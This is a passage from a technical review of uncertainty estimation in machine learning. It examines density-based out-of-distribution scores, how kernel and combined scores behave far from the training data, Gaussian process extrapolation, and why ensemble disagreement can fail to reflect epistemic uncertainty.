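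But the second term is zero at 0 g, where there are no beans, because every line through the origin agrees there. Adding an intercept moves the minimum to the mean weight of 5.4 g. A single Gaussian can't represent a gap in the data, so with the intercept the variance is lower at 7.5 g, between the 6 g and 9 g beans, than at 3 g, where there is a training bean (0.41 versus 0.47).

Park and Blei build the same relation into each layer of a neural network. A density uncertainty layer fits a Gaussian energy $E$ to its own inputs and adds noise to its outputs with variance $\gamma E(h)+\beta$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Running the network 25 times gives a candidate set whose spread grows as the layer inputs become less probable. Stacking layers partly solves the problem of gaps. In a toy regression with no data between −2 and 2, the spread rose in the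 gap. Since the first layer's energy is lowest there, the rise must come from the hidden layer.

On CIFAR-10, with a small residual network, the method had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.004, against 0.013 for the best alternative, at the same accuracy. With a much larger network, the errors were almost the same, at 0.010 against 0.011. For detecting images of house numbers as out of distribution (OOD), the method's AUROC was 0.893, with a standard deviation of 0.056 over three runs, against 0.880 for the best alternative. The difference was clearer for networks trained on CIFAR-100, at 0.800 against 0.681. However, the method's detection results come from the energy of the last convolutional layer, while the alternatives used the highest predicted probability. These results support density as an OOD score but don't test whether the spread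 of the outputs is useful.

### Keeping density as a score of its own

The simplest rule is to keep the two scores separate. Someone using Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, for instance, checks the feature density first and interprets the entropy of the prediction only if the density is high enough for the input to count as familiar.

Aldomà and colleagues go further and call the density part domain uncertainty, a third kind alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images. When the predictor abstained on the inputs with the most uncertain scores, mutual information gave the worst results of the scores compared, behind the aleatoric part and the highest predicted probability.

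They also tried the joint probability $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Multiplying the highest predicted probability by the true input density gave a clear improvement. As they acknowledge, no deployed system has the true density, so this result shows the most that a density estimate could contribute, and a KDE may achieve less. The networks were also weak, with about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Ranking inputs by the product $p(x)\,p(\hat y\mid x)$, where $\hat y$ is the most likely class, can be practically the same as ranking them by density. The product's negative logarithm is $-\log p(x)-\log p(\hat y\mid x)$. With ten classes the second term is at most 2.3 nats, while log densities in feature space can differ by hundreds. Aldomà and colleagues also concede that a joint score doesn't show whether the doubt comes from noise, the predictor or the input, the distinction that motivated their proposal.

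### The same measurement under opposite names

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all calibration features as its aleatoric score. Mukhoti and colleagues instead treat low feature density as epistemic. The argument for calling low density aleatoric is that blur, occlusion and poor light push an image's features away from the bulk of the data, and a better model can't recover what the camera didn't record.

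The epistemic score is a weighted sum of three quantities: how one-sided the pull of the nearest neighbours is, how few directions the neighbours vary in, and how much the features change between layers. The pull fades with distance, so it goes to zero for an input far from everything, and the method counts that as good support.

On 21,324 detections in street videos, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.048. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the scores measure different things, because Kumar and colleagues chose the weights partly to reduce the correlation. A low correlation also doesn't show that each score measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for. For example, a blurred pedestrian and a type of vehicle missing from the data can both lie far from the mean.

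The name determines what the system does. Kumar and colleagues switch to a larger model when the epistemic score is high and the aleatoric score is low. Because they treat Mahalanobis distance as aleatoric, an unfamiliar vehicle with a large distance counts as a bad image, and the system doesn't switch. Under the other convention, the same distance would be a reason to switch or to collect more data. Anyone comparing published "aleatoric" scores needs to check how each one was computed.

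### When to add, multiply or keep apart

**Adding** the scores makes sense when both are in the same units and the decision depends only on the total error. NUQ's scores share units in theory, but in feature space their sum can reflect only one of them. For example, with 640 features and 20 neighbours, half from each class and all at the same distance from the input, the formula gives an epistemic score of about 0.000003 at a distance of 20 bandwidths and about 4,300 at 22. The total is therefore either the aleatoric score alone or an implausibly large number, and the bandwidth determines the distance at which it switches.

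Scores in different units, such as an entropy and a log density, need a common scale before they can be combined. A second model fitted to held-out errors provides one, and this is the best choice if those errors resemble the ones expected in use. If the held-out data contain only familiar inputs, they provide little evidence of how much weight a very low density should get. Kumar and colleagues instead take the square root of the sum of the squared scores, so 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5. Independent standard deviations combine this way, but rescaling two scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't turn them into standard deviations.

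**Multiplying** is right when a zero in either factor means there is nothing to worry about. In *CUPID*, Xu and Fan (2026) describe their epistemic score as roughly the output's sensitivity times the input's deviation from the training data. A product is reasonable here because an unusual background does no harm if the output doesn't depend on it. But a classifier can also be insensitive because its probabilities have saturated near 0 and 1, and then the product is close to zero however strange the input is. The product fails for the same reason on the isolated input in the three-point example. Setting a minimum value above zero for each factor prevents this.

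**Keeping the scores apart** is better when a high value of each should lead to a different action. An ambiguous but familiar scan may need a second image, while an unfamiliar one may need a specialist or new training data. In the street videos, using the two scores separately saved 13.6 percentage points more computation than using their total. Even for error detection alone, which score works better can depend on the data. When Xu and Fan tried to detect misclassified medical images, their aleatoric score did better on one dataset (an AUROC of 0.870 against 0.769) and their epistemic score on another (0.855 against 0.769).

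Separate scores also don't need a common scale. One can set each threshold on held-out familiar inputs, for example so that 1% of them exceed the density threshold and 5% exceed the entropy threshold. The two scores then flag at most 6% of familiar inputs between them, and one can see which score triggered each alarm. Keeping the scores separate is the safest default when there are no labelled errors from the conditions the predictor will face.

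## How density and combined scores behave far from the data

A threshold chosen on familiar inputs works only if the score keeps rising as inputs become less familiar. According to the formulas, a kernel density score keeps rising if computed carefully, but the combined score can fall at first and then grow very rapidly.

### The tail of a kernel estimate

Let $D$ be the distance from an input to the nearest training point. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h$ centered on that point contributes $e^{-D^2/2h^2}$, which is 0.61 at one bandwidth, 0.011 at three and $2\times10^{-22}$ at ten. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero beyond about 14 bandwidths, and double precision beyond about 39, so all inputs farther away get the same density score, zero. Any ratio of kernel sums, such as the Nadaraya-Watson estimate, becomes 0/0 there.

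This can happen to familiar inputs too. With 640 independent features and $h=1$, ordinary training points are about 36 bandwidths apart, so every kernel value between them rounds to zero in single precision.

Working with logarithms solves the problem, provided that one factors out the largest term before summing:

$$-\log\sum_i e^{-D_i^2/2h^2}=\frac{D^2}{2h^2}-\log\sum_i e^{-(D_i^2-D^2)/2h^2}.$$

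The last logarithm lies between 0 and $\log N$, which is 10.8 for 50,000 training points. The first term grows from 200 at a distance of 20 bandwidths to 220.5 at 21. Far from the data, a Gaussian density score therefore depends almost entirely on the squared distance to the nearest training point.

That ordering comes from the Gaussian's tail. Suppose the training data form two tight clusters far apart, one of 1,000 points and one of five. Input P is 20 bandwidths from the large cluster. Input Q is 10 from the small cluster and 100 from the large one. A Gaussian kernel gives Q a density more than $10^{62}$ times that of P. The heavier-tailed kernel $1/(1+u^2)$ gives P about 17 times the density of Q, because the 1,000 points still contribute substantially at P's distance. A kernel that is zero beyond one bandwidth gives both inputs a density of zero.

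We can't tell from the data which order is right. Every training point here has close neighbours, so cross-validation tests the kernels only over short distances. A kernel that matched the Gaussian out to four bandwidths and then fell more slowly would give held-out data almost the same likelihood, but it could rank distant inputs quite differently.

### The combined score on two training points

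The epistemic score in NUQ depends on the label variance divided by the density. Far from the data, both usually shrink towards zero, so the score depends on which shrinks faster.

Suppose two training points, one from each class, lie on a line three bandwidths apart, with $h=1$. An input moving away from both is $D$ from the nearer point and $D+3$ from the other. Putting these distances into the published formula gives the following values.

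| Distance $D$ from the nearer point | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated density | 0.20 | 0.0022 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ | $2.5\times10^{-15}$ |
| Farther point's share of the weight | 0.011 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | $1.7\times10^{-10}$ | $4.2\times10^{-13}$ |
| Standard deviation $\tau$ | 0.087 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 4.8 |
| Epistemic score $U_e$ | 0.14 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 7.7 |
| $U_e$ with a logistic kernel | 0.43 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

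With the Gaussian kernel, the score three bandwidths from the training point is about a ninth of its value at that point. At six bandwidths, it again equals its value at the training point. It passes 1 at about 7.1 bandwidths, although excess risk can't exceed 1, and is above 3,000 by ten bandwidths.

To see why, write $g$ for the gap between the two points. Once the farther point's share is small, the label variance is roughly equal to that share, $e^{-gD-g^2/2}$. The density falls as $e^{-D^2/2}$. Dividing one by the other gives

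$$\tau^2\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(D-g)^2}{2}-g^2\right),$$

which has its minimum at $D=g$. Up to that distance the labels become unanimous faster than the data thin out, and after it the density wins.

The score also depends on the input's direction and on the kernel. If the input moves away while staying equally far from both points, the label variance stays at 0.25, so the score only rises. The logistic kernel, one of the alternatives that Kotelevskii and colleagues list, falls off as $e^{-D}$. With this kernel, the farther point's share levels off at about 5%, so the score keeps rising apart from a slight dip near one bandwidth. They found that the choice of kernel made little difference in practice, which is plausible close to the data but not far from it.

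The dip can change whether the model abstains. Their rule adds a multiple of $\tau$ to the estimated error and abstains if the total exceeds the penalty for abstaining. With a multiplier of 1.96, the total is 0.18 at the training point and 0.02 three bandwidths away. If the penalty is 0.1, the rule abstains at the training point but answers three bandwidths away, where there is no similar data. The rule also requires the estimated density to be above zero, but a Gaussian density is above zero everywhere until it underflows.

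Two points are far too few for the normal approximation behind $\tau$. The same problem arises with any dataset when the input is far from all of its points. Where data are sparse but not absent, the score can still help. In a toy experiment, Kotelevskii and colleagues found their rule more useful at a low-density point than one that ignored $\tau$. They clip the epistemic score at 1 in their plot.

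Rounding can also wrongly send the score to zero if a program computes the label variance as $\hat\eta(1-\hat\eta)$ from the leading class's share. In single precision, that share rounds to exactly 1 beyond about 4 bandwidths, so the score drops to zero when it has barely begun to rise. In double precision, this happens at about 11 bandwidths, after the score has reached the tens of thousands.

### When only the nearest neighbours count

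The published algorithm sums over only the $K$ nearest training points for speed. If all $K$ share a label, the label variance is exactly zero, and so is the epistemic score, no matter how far the input is from those points. Replacing the kernel density with one Gaussian per class doesn't help, because zero variance divided by a small positive density is still zero.

Distant inputs are especially prone to this. As an input moves away in one direction, its $K$ nearest neighbours become the training points farthest out in that direction, and those often belong to one class. If all 20 neighbours were B, NUQ would give the 15 g object zero on both scores, meaning complete certainty.

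This failure can't have affected most of the OOD images in the ImageNet experiments, or the AUROCs there would have been poor. The reason may be that 20 neighbours rarely agree when there are 1,000 classes. The failure is much more likely in a problem with two or three well-separated classes.

The readme of the released code, *NUQ Uncertainty*, labels the returned scores as log uncertainties, which helps with underflow. It doesn't mention a minimum label variance or an upper limit on the score. Scoring a few absurd inputs, such as a training example with every feature multiplied by 100, is a useful check before relying on any implementation. A logarithm of minus infinity, or a score lower than those of ordinary test inputs, means that the label variance needs a minimum. With that minimum and the score capped at 1, inputs far from the data all get the maximum score, which is sensible.

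### Returning to the prior

A Gaussian process behaves in this way by design. It starts from a prior distribution over functions, in which a kernel $k(x,x')$ states how strongly the values at two inputs are related, and then conditions on the data. For training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and noise variance $s^2$, the variance of the function at $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x))=k(x,x)-\mathbf k^\top\left(K+s^2I\right)^{-1}\mathbf k,$$

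where $\mathbf k$ holds the values $k(x,x_i)$ and $K$ holds the values between training inputs. With a Gaussian-shaped kernel, $k(x,x)$ is a constant and $\mathbf k$ vanishes far from the data, so the variance returns to its prior value. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) draws the parallel with kernel density estimation: in both cases a training point matters only to inputs close to it.

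For the two training points above, with a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the Gaussian process variance is 0.01 at a training point, 0.64 one length scale away, 0.98 at two and 0.9999 at three. The variance doesn't dip, because once the kernel is fixed the formula doesn't use the labels. Far from the data, a Gaussian process classifier with a zero-mean prior returns to even odds, whereas the logistic regression gave the 15 g object odds of 485 million to one.

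However, the height of the plateau and how fast the variance approaches it are both assumptions. With some other kernels, the variance never levels off. For example, a linear kernel gives Bayesian linear regression, whose variance grows without limit.

In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) tested how much such assumptions matter in a particle physics problem. They reconstructed a function that describes how up and down quarks share a proton's momentum. Its input $x$ is the fraction of that momentum a quark carries. They generated synthetic data from a known version of the function, with the kinematics and error structure of 248 real measurements, so they could compare each method's uncertainty with its actual error. The data covered $x$ from about 0.07 to 0.75.

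Within that range, the five Gaussian process kernels were similarly well calibrated. Elmer and colleagues measured the ratio of actual error to predicted uncertainty, which should be close to 1, and found values from 0.63 to 1.15. The test was weak because it used only one synthetic dataset and at most 14 independent directions per kernel, but it gives little reason to prefer one kernel over another. Outside the range, the plain versions had large uncertainties that depended on the kernel.

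They then multiplied the function by $x^\alpha(1-x)^\beta$ to build in its expected behaviour at the two ends. This improved the reconstruction where there were data, but it also multiplied the prior standard deviation by the same factor, so the uncertainty shrank to zero as $x$ approached 0, where there were no data. Between $x=0.01$ and $x=0.001$, the factor falls about tenfold if $\alpha=1$ and about threefold if $\alpha=0.5$. In neural network fits, the two choices agreed in the data region and differed substantially below it. The Gaussian processes' narrow bands missed the true function at small $x$.

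A second test didn't reveal the problem. Elmer and colleagues used the reconstructed function in predictions for another experiment, HERA, which reaches smaller $x$. The fit was practically unchanged with the Gaussian-shaped kernel. They held every other contribution to the predictions fixed, and an error in one component may have been too small to notice. Extrapolating with a Gaussian process therefore calls for refitting it with several plausible kernels and prior assumptions. If the uncertainty bands differ outside the data, the width of any single band mostly reflects the choice of model.

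### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

Even a perfect density estimate would measure only how common an input is, and a model can answer common inputs wrongly and rare ones correctly.

NUQ separated the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R from ordinary photographs almost perfectly, so it flagged nearly all of them, whether or not the network classified them correctly. That makes it excellent for detecting a change of style, but if the goal is to catch the network's mistakes, the correctly classified renditions it flags are false alarms.

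Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many applications need the predictor to handle mild changes, such as scans from a different hospital, not just flag them. The two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained an image classifier to be uncertain on a set of outlier images, its accuracy on images with harmless changes fell by over 10%.

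The opposite failure can happen with ordinary inputs. Suppose that next year the A beans average 6 g and the B beans 4 g. The mixture of weights stays the same, so the density scores, the predictions and any measure of the predictions' spread don't change. But the sorter's error rate rises from 16% to 84%. Only new labels can reveal the swap. Kotelevskii and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the relation between input and label stays the same.

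Inputs from new classes can also have features close to those of the training data, as happens with feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs.

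To test how much of this a better distance measure could recover, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and OOD images, though a real detector wouldn't have the OOD images to train on. On a difficult set of unknown classes, the error was still over 5% even with features from the largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear detector might reduce it. In a separate test on four smaller networks, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of OOD data will appear.

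Density also depends on how the input is recorded. The mixture of bean weights is symmetric around 5 g, so a 2 g bean and an 8 g bean are equally familiar. If the sorter records the logarithm of the weight instead, the density at each bean is multiplied by its weight, and the 8 g bean becomes four times as familiar as the 2 g bean, though neither bean has changed. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio between the density of OOD inputs and that of familiar ones doesn't have this problem, but computing it requires a model of the OOD inputs.

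### Why generative models can prefer foreign images

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, and many such models can report a density for any new image. Papers from 2018 and 2019 by Nalisnick, Choi, Hendrycks and others, which Li and colleagues cite, found that these models can give OOD images a higher density than familiar ones, which makes density an unreliable way to detect strange inputs.

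*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case of this effect. A normalising flow's density score had an AUROC of 0.084 for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, so a house number usually scored as more familiar than a photograph, as also happened with density on a network's early layers. The flow's AUROC was 0.513, close to chance, when CIFAR-100 images replaced the house numbers.

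One explanation is that high density does not imply high probability in many dimensions. If images had 3,072 independent pixel values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the image with the highest density would be uniform grey, with every value at 0, but nearly all samples would lie about 55 units away from it. OOD images with less contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.8, would have a log density 553 nats higher on average, while the log density of familiar images would vary by only about 39 nats. A density score would therefore rank practically every OOD image as more familiar, even if the density were exactly right. House numbers often have plain backgrounds, so something like this probably contributes to the results above.

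Kernel estimates on raw pixels have the same weakness. In the example, two familiar images are about 78 units apart, but the grey image is only about 55 units from each. Both a KDE and nearest-neighbour distance would rank it as the most familiar image. Real pixels are correlated, which weakens the effect. Scoring a blank image is a quick way to check for it.

One fix is to test for typicality by flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. This would catch the low-contrast images, but it would miss an image in which every pixel value is 1, because that image's log density is exactly average. Li and colleagues object that there are several notions of typicality, which can behave very differently, and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

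Their own, more basic explanation is that the density of familiar inputs doesn't determine whether an input is more likely to have come from somewhere else. In their example, familiar data are centred at 0 and OOD data at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left does better, at 0.921, because it ranks every input by how far right it lies.

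This example is limited evidence against density, because the wrong model outperforms the true density only when its error happens to be in the right direction for the OOD data. If the OOD data were centred at −2, the wrong model would score 0.079 and the true density would still score 0.855. Density is a reasonable hedge when we have no idea what the OOD inputs look like.

Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model fitted familiar data less and less well, but OOD detection improved at every step. Among normalising flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those with better likelihoods weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model's training loss also failed as an OOD score. Other researchers have blamed the architecture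 of particular flows for such failures. Whatever the causes, the likelihood of held-out familiar data is a poor guide for choosing a density model for OOD detection.

### What a bound on the error would need

Density can still help to predict errors. Ji and colleagues divide a network's inputs into regions by which of its units are active, and score each region by an upper bound on a smoothed version of its error:

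$$\text{smoothed training error}+\frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $P$ is the region's share of the training data after a kernel spreads each training point over similar regions. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Discarding the test images with the highest bounds raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, averaged over thresholds. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the score detected images of house numbers with AUROCs of 0.886 and 0.915 on two architectures, compared with 0.869 and 0.858 for entropy. Entropy was slightly better at detecting mistakes on familiar images.

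The bound is useless as a numerical estimate. With 50,000 training points and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.006, so the second term exceeds 1 unless a single region holds more than 0.6% of the data. A deep network has a vast number of regions, and most hold far less than that. The bound also applies to the smoothed error, which can differ from the error at the input itself.

Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, bound the error of the estimated probability itself. They use a Nadaraya-Watson classifier whose kernel is zero beyond a bandwidth $\lambda$. They assume that the true probability of each class changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which makes $L$ a Lipschitz constant, and that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

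$$|p(x)-\hat p(x)|\le L\lambda+\frac{2\sigma\,\alpha}{\kappa}.$$

The first term is the bias from averaging over a neighbourhood, which $\tau$ does not include. In the second term, $\kappa$ is the sum of the kernel weights, scaled so that a training point at $x$ counts as 1. $\sigma$ is an upper bound on the label noise (½ is enough for labels of 0 and 1). For $\kappa>1$, $\alpha=\sqrt{\kappa\ln(\sqrt{1+\kappa}/\delta)}$, and for $0<\kappa\le 1$ it is $\sqrt{\ln(\sqrt2/\delta)}$.

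In the bean sorter, the probability of B changes fastest at 5 g, by 0.5 per gram, so $L=0.5$. With $\lambda=0.2$ g and $\delta=0.05$, the formula bounds the estimate's error by 0.22 for the equivalent of 400 neighbours, 0.75 for 10, and 1.93 for one. The last bound excludes nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. When no training point lies within $\lambda$, $\kappa$ is zero and the formula gives no bound.

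A score ought to behave this way far from the data, and the smoothness constant makes this possible. Suppose we knew that every 9 g bean is a B. With $L=0.5$, the probability of B is at least 0.5 at 10 g, and from 11 g onwards it could be anything from 0 to 1. The 15 g object is well beyond 11 g, so seeing more 9 g beans would not narrow the range of possible probabilities for it.

Murali and colleagues note that one can approximate $L$ from the steepest change between pairs of data points, and they use a similar method in their experiments. If the classes don't overlap and the minimum distance $\gamma$ between them is known, $1/\gamma$ can replace $L$. On heartbeat recordings, the classifier's accuracy was above 96%. But an estimate of $L$ from beans between 1 g and 9 g gives the steepest change only within that range. Using it at 15 g assumes that nothing changes faster there, which we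 can't check with these data.

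## Why candidate outputs can agree far from the data

Unlike a density score, the spread of candidate outputs does not measure how far an input lies from the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. Disagreement can flag an unfamiliar input only if the members' outputs differ there, which depends on how each member extrapolates.

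### Straight lines far from the data

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. For example, $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)-0.4\max(0,x-4)$ has a slope of 0 up to $x=1$, 1 between 1 and 4, and 0.6 everywhere beyond 4, because it has no more kinks.

With many features, the kinks divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and the network is linear within each one. A straight path can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so an input that keeps moving in one direction must eventually reach a region it never leaves. From then on, every output of the network changes linearly with the distance $t$ travelled.

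In regression, member $m$ of an ensemble then predicts $a_m+b_m t$, and the variance between members is

$$\mathrm{Var}_m(a_m)+2t\,\mathrm{Cov}_m(a_m,b_m)+t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_m(b_m).$$

Unless all the slopes are equal, the last term eventually dominates and the variance grows with the squared distance. Variance should increase away from the data, but how fast it does so here doesn't depend on the actual error. Suppose three members agree at the edge of the data and continue with slopes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Ten units further out, their standard deviation is 0.82. If the true curve levels off at the edge, their average prediction is wrong by 10, about twelve times the standard deviation.

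Classifiers behave differently because they convert raw class scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax function. For two classes, the difference between the raw scores is the log-odds. Suppose two versions of the bean sorter have log-odds of $1.9(x-5)$ and $2.1(x-5)$ in favour of B.

| | 6 g | 8 g | 15 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, first version | 1.9 | 5.7 | 19 |
| Log-odds, second version | 2.1 | 6.3 | 21 |
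| Difference in log-odds | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Difference in the probability of B | 0.021 | 0.0015 | $5\times10^{-9}$ |

The disagreement in log-odds grows tenfold between 6 g and 15 g, just as it would in regression, but converting the log-odds to probabilities removes it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* gives $\mu(1-\mu)$ as the general upper limit on the variance of a probability with mean $\mu$, however much the raw scores differ. Dividing the variance by $\mu$, as that paper does, doesn't help, because class A would still contribute only about $10^{-9}$ nats at 15 g.

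If some members' log-odds rise with distance and others' fall, the ensemble settles into a split vote that no longer changes with distance. Each member becomes certain of its own answer, so the aleatoric part of the entropy goes to zero and the mutual information approaches the entropy of the vote. With five members and two classes, the mutual information can only settle at 0 nats (unanimous), 0.50 (four to one) or 0.67 (three to two).

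Measuring the spread of the log-odds avoids this saturation. But that spread is also three times as large for the 8 g bean as for the 6 g bean, even though the 8 g bean is familiar and much easier to classify.

### The theorems on ReLU classifiers

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the result for a single network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. In almost every direction, the probability of one class tends to 1 as the input moves away. The only condition, which they consider very weak, is that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the raw scores by a constant, only moves the effect farther out. They contrast this with a network made of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points, whose raw scores all fade to zero far away,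 so its class probabilities approach equality.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the argument to ensembles and dropout. They proved that, as one feature grows without limit, four measures settle at fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information. Their proof assumes that, in the final region, every raw score depends on every feature. In one of their toy examples, this assumption failed at about 6.3% of the plotted points.

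A score that settles at a fixed value could still flag everything far away if that value were high in every direction. But the theorem doesn't establish which value the score reaches, and the split votes above show that it can be anything from zero upwards. On two interlocking half-moons, Ulmer and Cinà found that mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be, but large areas of constant uncertainty still stretched away from the data.

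These results matter most where inputs can lie far from the data. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Sensor readings and database entries have no such limit. If a 4 g bean's weight arrives in milligrams, the sorter receives the number 4,000, and every version of it will classify the bean as a B with complete confidence. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their proof extends to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many newer networks use.

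### Young's two-region example

One reason candidate outputs can agree far from the data is that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly. Young gives a more general argument, starting with a problem that has only two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A hidden variable $J$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training examples are at input 0, where each label is a fair coin flip regardless of $J$. The task is to predict the label at input 1, which equals $J$.

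1. The training labels have the same distribution for both values of $J$, so a million of them carry no more information about $J$ than none.
2. The label at input 1 therefore stays completely uncertain, with an entropy of $\ln 2=0.69$ nats, however large the training set.
3. Anyone who knew $J$ would know the label. The mutual information between $J$ and the label is thus the full 0.69 nats, and the aleatoric part is zero.
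4. A single labelled example at input 1 reveals $J$ and removes all the uncertainty.

Many texts describe epistemic uncertainty both as the mutual-information term of the entropy split and as the part that more training data would remove. These descriptions conflict in this example, where the mutual-information term accounts for all the uncertainty but more data would remove none of it. The second description would make the uncertainty aleatoric, even though the aleatoric part is zero.

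Young accepts that counting data from elsewhere as "more data" removes the contradiction, but only by making reducibility depend on which data one can collect. Active-learning systems often respond to high epistemic scores by sampling more from the same source, which would not help here. Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove.

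The training data in the example never include input 1, but Young shows that rare coverage is nearly as bad. Suppose labels at input 1 match $J$ only 90% of the time, which makes the mutual information 0.37 nats. Ten labelled examples at input 1 would reduce it to at most 0.006 nats on average. But if only one training example in a million falls at input 1, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the 0.37 nats remains after 780,000 training examples.

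### The value of an observation

How much does one new observation $Z$ reduce the epistemic term? Write $D$ for the data so far and $Y_*$ for the label we want to predict. Young's answer, averaged over the possible data, is

$$\text{reduction}=I(J;Z\mid D)-I(J;Z\mid Y_*,D).$$

The first term is the information that $Z$ gives about $J$. The second is the information that $Z$ gives about $J$ once $Y_*$ is known. If familiar data carry no information about $J$, the first term is zero, so the reduction is zero or negative.

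Three bits are enough to produce a negative reduction. Let $J$ and $Y_*$ be independent coin flips, and let $Z$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Before we see $Z$, knowing $J$ doesn't help predict $Y_*$, so their mutual information is zero. Once we see $Z$, $J$ determines $Y_*$, so their mutual information rises to 0.69 nats. The total uncertainty about $Y_*$ is 0.69 nats both times, so the observation moves all of it from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part without making the prediction any worse.

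Young measured the effect with two Gaussian processes that are identical between −3 and 3 but have different amplitudes outside that range. At $x=4$, the epistemic term rose each time the training set grew, from 0.0115 nats with 2 points to 0.0145 nats with 32. The size of the effect depends on what $J$ covers. Here $J$ is only the choice of process, so the aleatoric term includes uncertainty about the function's value under a known process. Most people would call that uncertainty epistemic, and the extra data do reduce it.

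The rule leads to a statistical test. If the epistemic term falls significantly as familiar data accumulate, those data must carry information about $J$. The test was correct in all ten trials on a problem where the data carried no such information and in all ten on a problem where they did. But it needs the exact mutual information, which is available only when the process that generated the data is known, as in a simulation.

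### Two theorems on ensembles

Young proves, for two kinds of training, that the spread of an ensemble's outputs depends on how its members were trained, so the spread may not reflect the 0.69 nats at input 1.

The first theorem concerns networks that take a whole training set as input and learn from many simulated problems how to predict a further label. It makes three assumptions:

- The best possible prediction given the data is within the networks' reach, and it is the only one that minimises the average log loss.
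- With enough training, every network converges to it, whatever its random starting point.
- The measure of spread is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members agree.

In half of the simulated problems $J$ is 1, so the best prediction at input 1 is 50%. Every member learns to predict 50%, so the spread goes to zero while the mutual information stays at 0.69 nats. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the problem, where the correct value is 0.37 nats. The ensemble's estimate was 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000.

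The members in this example agree on even odds, which is the correct prediction given the data. Total entropy is therefore still at its maximum, so a system that abstains when total entropy is high would abstain here. But a system that uses mutual information to choose what to label next would treat input 1 as pure noise and skip the one example that would settle the question.

This theorem does not cover an ordinary classifier trained on one training set whose inputs are all 0. The training loss does not constrain the prediction at input 1, so the members have no unique best prediction to converge to there. Young's second theorem covers a simple case of this kind, a linear model with more features than training examples and noiseless labels.

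Suppose each ensemble member is a linear model with two weights, trained on a single example with input $(1,0)$ and output 2. Gradient descent moves the first weight to 2. The second weight keeps its random starting value, because the second feature of the training input is zero and so the gradient for that weight is always zero. At the input $(0,3)$, each member predicts three times its second weight. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance between members is $9\alpha^2$. With the same training data, the variance is therefore 0.09 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 9 for $\alpha=1$.

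In general the variance at an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\|P x\|^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ perpendicular to all the training inputs. If our prior belief about the true weights has standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\|Px\|^2$, so the ensemble is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. With 60 features, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, Young's experiments matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

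Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic term. For the linear model, this is true of the size of the spread but not of the ranking, so the spread is useless as an error bar but can still rank inputs. The factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input, so the ensemble orders them exactly as the correct variance does and would have the same AUROC.

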